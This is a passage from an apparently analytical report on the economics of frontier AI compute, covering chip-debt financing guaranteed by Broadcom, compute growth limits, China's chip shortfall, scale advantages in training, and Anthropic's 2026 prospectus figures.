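Suppose customers cut their spending and Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle still owed all $34.5 billion. If the racks sold for $32 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get their $30 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing, and the B lenders would get $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. If the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would have to pay $10 billion and the B lenders would get nothing.

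The resale price would depend on why Anthropic defaulted. If it had lost its customers to a rival, the rival would need more chips and might buy the racks. But if customers in general wanted less AI than developers had planned for, the racks would go on sale when few companies needed them. Broadcom would then have to pay out on its guarantee while its own orders were falling. Google could face claims at the same time, because Fluidstack is renting all five sites for Anthropic's use.

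Campbell and Pau describe the guarantee as a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips. Nvidia has used similar methods to sell more chips, but it has much more money to absorb a failure. Outside investors supply the cash, so the arrangement isn't circular in the sense of Broadcom paying for its own chips. But when a supplier guarantees its customer's debt, a large order is no longer proof that lenders trust the customer. The guarantee also affects control, since Broadcom could end up holding the lease if the customer defaults.

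Hutcheson, who doubts that financing will be the first limit on compute, considers Anthropic a good test because much of the money was arranged before its revenue surged. This is less true of the chip debt, which makes up more than two thirds of the total. Apollo and Blackstone completed that deal around the start of June 2026, after the surge. 董 reports that Anthropic had raised $65 billion from investors the month before, at a valuation of $965 billion. Google supported the data-center debt. So there is little evidence that anyone would have lent Anthropic this much in 2025, when it was smaller, without help from a supplier.

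Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), a press release of October 26, describes another vehicle that will buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The deal's size, nearly twice that of the June one, supports Hutcheson's conclusion. Broadcom is again providing support, for an amount equal to the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the chips.

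In August, SiliconANGLE relayed a report that Broadcom might seek $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt and about $30 billion of junior debt. The October deal was smaller than that total. Investors may have been reluctant, or Broadcom may want the rest for other customers, since Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* that the talks covered chips for "Anthropic and others."

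Suppliers may become unable to guarantee more debt before lenders become unwilling to lend. Apollo (2026) announced that the June deal was the start of a program to supply more than 20 gigawatts of compute through 2028 to developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips for 20 gigawatts would cost $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to guarantee $600 billion of that to cover the same proportion as in the June deal. Broadcom probably couldn't do this, so either other companies would have to share the risk or lenders would have to trust the developers themselves. Financing could become a limit by 2028 even though it wasn't one in 2026.

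### Waiting for chips and power

Using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for compute, depending on how much it invests.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
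| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A small order for compute can be filled from existing stock. Progressively larger orders need a new building, then more electricity than the local grid can spare, and eventually more chips than existing factories can make. Upgrading a chip factory takes two years, partly because ASML supplies most of the equipment and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. From the top row to the bottom, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the wait reaches four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year.

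Epoch AI expected these waits to slow the growth of compute a great deal. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI put the date at about 2035. The argument is that investors want to see the returns on one round of building before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. A simple calculation gives a similar result. Each 2.2-fold step adds 0.34 years to the wait, and the extra waits over five steps come to

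$$0.34 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) \approx 5 \text{ years}$$

So far, investors haven't waited. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's backers lent money for data centers before construction began, and the program Apollo announced runs through 2028. When rounds of building overlap, the delays don't add up in the same way. Epoch AI also acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months, which would cut the five-year delay to less than two years.

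Some builders are also much faster than the table suggests. xAI, now SpaceXAI, finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Building a new chip factory is harder to speed up, and a developer that needs more chips before one opens has to outbid other buyers.

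### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Compute in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, while the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The big cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance than it did a year earlier. Together, these two increases give growth of about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49).

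That figure covers only new sales. The total number of chips in use tripled in 2025 because sales had previously grown even faster. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow toward that rate. Leading developers can then increase their compute faster than that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

Epoch AI's latest estimates, from September 2026, show that the five largest developers together had 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The world had bought about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months. In that case, the five developers had 38% of the world's working compute, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18%, and OpenAI alone had 11%. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had about half.

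If a group of developers has a share $s$ of the world's compute, and its compute grows by a factor $g$ a year while the world's grows by $w$, the group would be using all of it after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln(g/w)}$$

years. The table starts from the shares at the end of 2025, assuming three months for installation.

| Yearly growth of the developers' compute | Yearly growth of the world's compute | All five | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI alone |
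| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 2.5× | 1.4 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 2.0 years | 3.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 4× | 3× | 3.3 years | 5.9 years | 7.7 years |

At the rates in the top row, the five developers would be using every AI chip in the world by the middle of 2027. That won't happen, because other companies need chips too, to choose advertisements and run open-weight models, for example. Growth would have to slow before then, or the world would have to produce more chips.

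But the top row is too pessimistic about how many years training runs can keep growing. The fivefold figure is for individual training runs, whereas OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A developer can make up the difference by giving its final training runs a larger share of its compute. In 2024, those runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. If training runs grow fivefold a year and total compute fourfold, their share has to rise 25% a year, and it would take about six years to quadruple. The developer would then run fewer experiments and have less capacity for customers.

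In the other rows, which are closer to what to expect, the five developers could keep growing their compute fourfold a year for roughly two to three years from the end of 2025. Money helps a single developer more than it helps all of them together, because one can outbid the others but they can't all increase their shares of the supply at once. When they bid against each other, they also raise the price of chips available at short notice.

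When the leading developers can't take a larger share, they can sustain fourfold annual growth in compute only if the world spends far more on chips. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Three years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $19 trillion a year, in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly but wouldn't stop growing, since even constant spending adds chips every year.

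### China has the power but not the chips

Power is less of an obstacle in China. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of electricity generation that could help China narrow the gap in AI. China also has substantial data center capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States.

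Chips are much scarcer. US export controls have kept Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, behind Nvidia in both performance and efficiency. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

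One estimate puts Horinger's capacity at about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Using Epoch AI's separate figure of 1.5 million H100 equivalents for Colossus 2, the share would be only 5%. Horinger also gets less computing capacity from each megawatt than OpenAI does. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, its computing equipment has 170 megawatts of power, which works out to about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 890 for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Cheap and plentiful electricity can make up for inefficient chips only if there are enough chips.

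A single site could be a misleading guide to China's total compute, which may be spread over more places. Cottier and Bye name two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Huawei's total sales are small too. By March 2026 it had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips, each with about three quarters of the performance of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 alone. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

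Chinese buyers would take more AI chips if they could get them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. By then Huawei's main problem will be shifting from memory to chip performance, which more money can't quickly fix while export controls remain.

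## Do larger developers have a cost advantage in training?

A developer that outbids its rivals for chips still has to earn back what it paid for them. Two claims about how a developer's size affects its ability to do so sound contradictory. The first, which economists call diminishing returns, is that each further gain in capability takes more compute than the last, so a developer gets less for each extra dollar it spends. The second, economies of scale, is that a developer can sell a trained model to any number of customers, so its cost per customer falls as it sells more.

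Training can have diminishing returns and still give developers with more users a cost advantage, because the returns concern how much a model improves with spending, while the advantage concerns the training cost per user. Similarly, doubling a film's budget doesn't make the film twice as good, but the studio pays for it only once, however many people watch it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured the diminishing returns to training compute in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. With ten times the compute, a model's odds of answering correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, were about 2.2 times as high. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would reach 69% with ten times the compute, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The third tenfold increase takes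 a hundred times as much additional compute as the first and adds less than half as many percentage points.

### Spreading the cost of a model

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research and training to produce one new model a year, and 50 cents on serving customers for every dollar of sales. Its total cost per dollar of sales is

$$c = \frac{F}{S} + v$$

where $F$ is the yearly fixed cost of research and training, $S$ is yearly sales and $v$ is the serving cost per dollar. If the developer has to replace the model every six months, and each replacement costs another $10 billion, $F$ doubles.

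| Yearly sales | Cost per dollar of sales, one new model a year | Cost per dollar of sales, two new models a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| $20 billion | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| $60 billion | $0.67 | $0.83 |

The developer breaks even at $20 billion of sales if it trains one model a year, and at $40 billion if it trains two. Replacing models twice as often also doubles the gap in training cost between the largest and smallest sellers, from 83 cents per dollar of sales to $1.67.

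The figures in the table don't depend on how good the model is. Diminishing returns matter when a developer decides whether to spend another $10 billion on a better model. That would add 17 cents of cost per dollar of sales for a developer with $60 billion in sales, and a full dollar for one with $10 billion. The larger developer can therefore afford to spend more, even if the extra money buys only a small lead.

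Anthropic's compute costs have fallen in this way relative to its revenue as sales have grown. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent 91 cents on R&D compute and 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, it spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue on all compute. Anthropic also replaces its models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old.

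### Experiments cost more than final training runs

The table's right-hand column assumes that the developer pays the full $10 billion again for each new model. Whether that is realistic depends on what the money is spent on. The next table converts Denain and Wu's shares for final training runs, published in March 2026, into dollars.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
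| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each developer's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, because a developer pays for training some months before it releases the result. For most models they estimated the number of operations in the final run and converted it to dollars:

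$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

For example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours if the chips run at a quarter of their peak speed, and costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The shares for final runs are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that is too low because the calculation still counts the experiments used to develop them. Z.ai's figure covers only compute it bought from other companies, so its true share is probably lower. OpenAI's accounts spread some research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. If it was three, OpenAI's share would be 8%. None of these corrections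 would raise the share for final runs above half.

Experiments cost so much because a developer has many ideas to test for each model it releases. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so some of the tests have to be large. If GPT-4.5's final run cost $420 million, ten trials at a tenth of that scale would have cost another $420 million.

A developer can use what it learns from experiments on one model to build later ones. Suppose that $1 billion of the $10 billion in the example pays for the final run and $9 billion for research. A second final run each year, with no new research, would raise the fixed cost to $11 billion. A developer with $60 billion of sales would then pay 68 cents per dollar of sales, instead of the 83 cents it would pay if it also repeated the research spending. The cost of faster replacement is somewhere in between, because a second model that used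 no new research would hardly be better than the first.

Followers may be able to skip many of the experiments, although the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai don't show whether they do. They can distill a leader's model, learn from papers and rumors, and narrow their search once they know that something is possible.

A follower that pays 40% of the leader's fixed cost needs 40% of the leader's sales to have the same fixed cost per dollar of sales. In the example, a follower that repeats the $1 billion final run and a third of the research pays $4 billion and breaks even at $8 billion of sales, while the leader needs $20 billion. This assumes that the follower can charge the same prices and serve its model at the same cost.

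### Do larger developers use compute more efficiently?

A developer can have lower costs per customer without being any better at training. To compare how well developers use compute, Mertens and colleagues fitted this equation to their 809 models:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's test score and $c_i$ is its training compute. The term $\delta_t$ is the progress all developers share in a given period, $\nu_j$ is the effect specific to one developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual for the individual model.

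All ten major developers in the study used compute more efficiently than small developers did. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient. But developers of larger models appeared less efficient than developers of smaller ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

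At the frontier, these differences mattered much less than the amount of compute. Between the best model in the early part of the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the late part, GPT-4.5, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the growth in compute could account for the entire improvement. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

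Major developers cut the compute needed to reach a low score, one that models had already passed in January 2023, by a factor of 50. So a smaller developer with good methods can reach an old level of capability with much less compute, but it still needs a great deal of compute to lead.

The study counts only the compute in a model's own training run, calculated from its parameters and tokens. It leaves out experiments, which cost more than the run itself, and the attempts a model makes during RL. A small model that learned from a larger model's outputs also looks very efficient, because the study doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Microsoft's figure of 60.5 may therefore partly reflect other models' training.

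### Paying once or paying for every answer

A reasoning model often does better if it produces more tokens before it answers. The developer then pays for the improvement every time a customer asks something, which raises $v$ in the example. More RL training is a fixed cost, so it raises $F$. Larger developers' cost advantage depends partly on whether extra tokens or extra training is the cheaper way to improve a model.

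Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared them using charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If the score rises by $b$ points with each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes an increase of

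$$10^{60/b}$$

For inference, $b$ is 30 and the answer is 100. Ord reads the slope for RL as half as steep, so $b$ is 15 and the answer is 10,000.

Because $b$ is in the exponent, small differences in reading the chart matter. If the score rises from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute, $b$ is 16.5 and RL needs about 4,300 times more compute instead of 10,000. A later chart, which follows o1 and then o3 from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, gives about 7,400. In each case, RL needs thousands of times more compute to match a hundredfold increase in inference.

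Scaling up RL was inexpensive at first, because developers started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds only about 9% to the total cost of training. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord thought in November 2025 that the leading developers were close to using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

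By his estimate, using ten times as much RL improves results about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer. A developer could therefore use the extra RL to get the same results with a third of the tokens. Suppose RL accounts for $1 billion of the fixed cost in the example. A tenfold increase would cost another $9 billion and save two thirds of the cost of serving customers. That saving is $3.3 billion a year for a developer with $10 billion of sales, which is too little to justify the increase, but $20 billion for one with $60 billion of sales, which is enough. The next tenfold increase would cost $90 billion and save the larger developer only another $6.7 billion. Because of these diminishing returns, the larger developer can justify only one more tenfold increase than the smaller one.

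Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's analysis but considers both the cost of long answers and the 10,000-fold figure overstated. The cost of reaching a given result falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Test scores may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do especially well on tests.

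The data on RL are also thin, coming from a few points on charts from one company, OpenAI. One version of the charts gives relative amounts of compute, which confirm a hundredfold range, but OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute amounts. It also had little reason to economize on RL compute while that was a small part of the cost.

Better algorithms and tasks could improve the returns to RL compute. Epoch AI cites a study in which one RL method's scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as those of GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's scores rose twice as steeply with RL compute as they do now, it would need only a hundredfold increase in RL compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Epoch AI thinks better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns already, which is plausible because tasks and compute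 are complements.

Ord also concluded that developers might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. This conclusion relied on pretraining having stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly during 2026, which is strong evidence against a stall.

Falling inference costs would increase the advantage of size. If each seller trains one model a year and serving costs 50 cents per dollar of sales, the smallest seller's total cost per dollar of sales is 2.25 times the largest's. If serving cost only 10 cents, the ratio would be 4.1, because fixed costs would make up more of the total.

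### How many developers can the market support?

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than several can. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that AI models have some of the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, and serving each additional user costs little. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, since they can adapt the same model to write code, plan trips and give health advice.

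If $n$ equally large developers share a market of total size $S$, they can all cover their costs as long as

$$n \le \frac{(1-v)\,S}{F}$$

With the numbers from the example, a $60 billion market can support three developers. If the fixed cost triples, the market can support only one, but if the market triples as well, it can support three again. Korinek and Vipra expected both the fixed cost and the market to grow and thought it unclear which would grow faster.

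In 2026 the market grew faster than training costs. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in about eight months, while the cost of training frontier models takes a year to rise that much. Total compute spending, which includes inference, grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You. One year of such growth doesn't show that revenue will continue to grow faster than costs.

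The formula also assumes that prices stay the same when more developers enter. If customers see the models as interchangeable, developers may undercut each other until prices barely cover serving costs, and nobody earns back the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this in 2024. Several digital platforms went through years of such losses before a few survivors could raise prices, so fierce competition may eventually lead to concentration. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising costs were already contributing to concentration in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google in effect took over three smaller AI companies, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

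Other forces that helped platforms grow are weaker in frontier AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins, and user data isn't the main source of improvement. But changing suppliers takes effort, and an entrant has to pay extra to attract researchers, who prefer employers with plenty of compute.

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model does faster research and so widens its lead. The lead widens only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. If several developers have models of similar quality, they may all speed up together. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

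The two economists have already softened their argument because of the number of competitors. The first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described "a strong tendency" towards natural monopoly when GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The top models were so close that people comparing answers would prefer the first-ranked to the fourth-ranked only 57.7% of the time. One of the top three came from xAI, which released it only 17 months after the company was founded. The later version of the paper says only that economies of scale and scope may create a tendency towards greater concentration.

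The figure of 16 overstates how open the market was, because GPT-4 was a fixed target that became cheaper to reach every month, while the frontier kept moving. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of compute. Other developers were not far behind in capability. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

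Revenue has been more concentrated than capability. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra noted that OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue. At the end of 2023, 69% of spending on generative AI had gone to OpenAI's products and to Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models. By late 2024, several companies could make a good model, but far fewer had enough sales to spread its cost widely.

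Google, Meta and SpaceX can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and investors have covered losses at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the presence of five large developers doesn't prove that the market can support five. Korinek and Vipra used xAI's rise to illustrate how open the market was to anyone with enough money. But xAI's parent, SpaceX, now rents some of its data-center capacity to competitors. xAI was evidently able to build a competitive model quickly, but finding enough customers for it may have been harder.

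### Buying chips and keeping them busy

Two developers with equally good training methods can pay different amounts for the same computation. If a chip costs $p$ an hour and does useful work for a share $u$ of the time, an hour of useful work costs $p/u$. A developer that pays $2 an hour and keeps its chips busy 80% of the time therefore pays $2.50 for each useful hour. A rival that gets a 10% discount pays $1.80 an hour, but if its chips are busy only 60% of the time, each useful hour costs it $3.

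Larger developers can get computing power at a lower price. Google avoids paying part of a supplier's profit by designing its own chips, which makes sense only for a company that needs a great many. But a large buyer in a hurry may pay more than a small one, because few sellers have that much capacity to spare. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links such purchases to Anthropic's swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third.

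A developer can avoid paying for chips at short notice by signing long contracts, but it then bears the risk that demand falls short. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this risk as a threat to Anthropic's margins. Suppose the developer in the example commits to $30 billion of serving capacity because it expects $60 billion of sales. If it sells only $40 billion, its cost is $1.00 per dollar of sales, compared with 75 cents if it could have cut its capacity to match. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Owning them would fix more of its costs in advance.

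Large developers may find it easier to keep chips busy. If customers' use rises and falls independently, total use fluctuates only ten times as much with a hundred times as many customers, so the developer needs less spare capacity per customer. But many people use AI during the same working hours, and that part of the fluctuation doesn't cancel out. A developer with a large research program can run experiments on the idle chips during quiet hours.

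Smaller developers can get some of the same benefit by renting from a cloud company that serves many customers, although the cloud company may keep part of the savings. A company that owns more chips than its customers need can rent out the idle ones, as Epoch AI reports SpaceX doing. That recovers some of the chips' cost but gives the company's rivals more compute to train and serve their models.

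## How does compute turn into revenue, and who keeps the money?

A developer can charge customers for each token, sell subscriptions, build its model into a finished product, or keep the model for its own work. Anthropic earns most of its money by charging for tokens. Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage brought in about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Under this pricing, customers who use more compute pay more.

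A subscription brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses. If the price is $20 a month and the average subscriber costs $5 to serve, the developer can afford only a few who cost $60, so it has to limit how much each subscriber can use.

A developer that sells a finished product, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, can charge for the work instead of the tokens. Suppose fixing a bug takes $2 worth of tokens and saves a programmer an hour worth $80. A company that sells only tokens has to stay close to the token prices of similar models, but a company whose tool the programmer likes might be able to charge $10. The company selling the tool doesn't have to have trained the model. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (QbitAI, 2026) points out that Cursor, a programming tool, offers models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore both supplies Cursor and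 competes with it.

A model that the developer keeps for its own research brings in no revenue, so the developer's accounts record only the cost. Any financial benefit comes later, when customers pay for another model that the first one helped the developer build faster.

### Selling compute or using it for research

Research and customers compete for the same chips. Downing found that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. That share is surprisingly small given how much revenue serving brought in. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving the tokens that brought in its $16.3 billion of revenue, or about $6.80 of sales for each dollar spent on serving.

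At that average rate, a chip that costs $2 an hour brings in about $13.60 of sales. Anthropic pays for the chip either way, so if a customer is waiting, an hour of research costs it $13.60 in lost sales. Let $w$ be the sales from an hour of serving, $g$ the extra profit a month from what the developer learns in an hour of research, and $T$ the number of months that the profit lasts. Research is the better use of the chip if

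$$gT > w$$

If the resulting model sells for six months, $g$ has to be more than about $2.27 a month.

The true threshold is probably lower. No customers are waiting for the chips in quiet hours, and the next customer may not pay the average price. The developer can also apply what it learns to later models, so $T$ may be longer than six months.

A developer can avoid choosing between serving a customer and doing research by renting another chip. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the developer can serve the customer on it and do the research on the chip it already has, so the hour of research costs only $3. The developer should keep renting until another hour would bring in less than $3 in either use. Anthropic rented extra compute on a very large scale in the third quarter of 2026.

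### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

The best evidence on a developer's finances is Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. In the table, the first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
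| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| All operating expenses | $6.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$974 million | −$567 million |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.41 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

The second quarter was the only one of the past seven in which Anthropic made an operating profit, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Rijo quotes the company as attributing the loss that followed mainly to $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute, which costs "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The donation charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of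 about $1.4 billion.

Short-term compute made up about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic's phrase "significantly more" doesn't give the size of the premium, but even a small one would matter. If short-term compute costs a fraction $x$ more than compute under a long contract, Anthropic paid an extra

$$\$5.0\text{ billion} \times \frac{x}{1+x}$$

A 13% premium comes to about $570 million, enough to account for the whole operating loss, and a 50% premium to $1.7 billion.

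Anthropic also charged customers less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15%. If customers would have bought just as much at the old prices, the $600 million would account for nearly three of those four percentage points. Some customers surely bought more because prices fell, so the real effect was smaller, but lower prices reduced the margin as well as short-term compute.

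### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but an operating loss of $693 million. According to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the estimated value of Anthropic's liabilities. Most of that came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, those shares are worth more, and accounting rules require the company to record the increase as a loss.

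Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and receives a note that converts into 0.3% of the company. If the company's value rises from $333 billion to $1 trillion, the note is worth $3 billion, and the company records a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who own a smaller share of the company once the note converts. A company can therefore report a large loss because investors think it is doing well. The same kind of charge accounts for most of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter.

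Cash gives a better picture of whether Anthropic could pay its bills. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 and that it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. Some of its costs, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash.

### Revenue per dollar of compute is not a gross margin

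Anthropic calls its revenue per dollar of compute "compute efficiency". The figure was below 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025, then tripled in six months before falling back. If compute were the only cost of serving customers, and all compute went to serving them, $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute would mean a gross margin of 52%, and $1.72 would mean 42%.

Gross margin subtracts only the cost of delivering what the company sold, so it excludes research, which uses most of Anthropic's compute. Counting only the $2.4 billion cost of serving tokens gives a gross margin of 85% for the first half of 2026, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Before Anthropic released its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used data on compute to estimate the second quarter's gross margin at about 44%, close to the 45% that comes from counting all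 of the first half's compute as a cost of sales.

The 85% figure correctly measures the share Anthropic keeps from selling one more token with a model it already has. It would be misleading as a measure of the business's profitability, because most of the company's revenue comes from models at most six months old. If it stopped doing research to save money, it would soon have much less to sell.

Revenue per dollar of compute can also fall when a developer spends more on research, which may raise its revenue the next year. It falls too when the developer has to cut prices or pay more for chips, which brings nothing in return. From the second quarter to the third, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, or $1.26 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute. Its price cuts and short-term contracts explain part of this poor return, and the rest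 could be research that will pay off later.

### Long commitments and customers who can leave

By the November amendment, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Its commitment to Google's cloud was $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion a week earlier, according to Rijo. MarketWatch reports the timing.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
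| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026–September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027–December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031–2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

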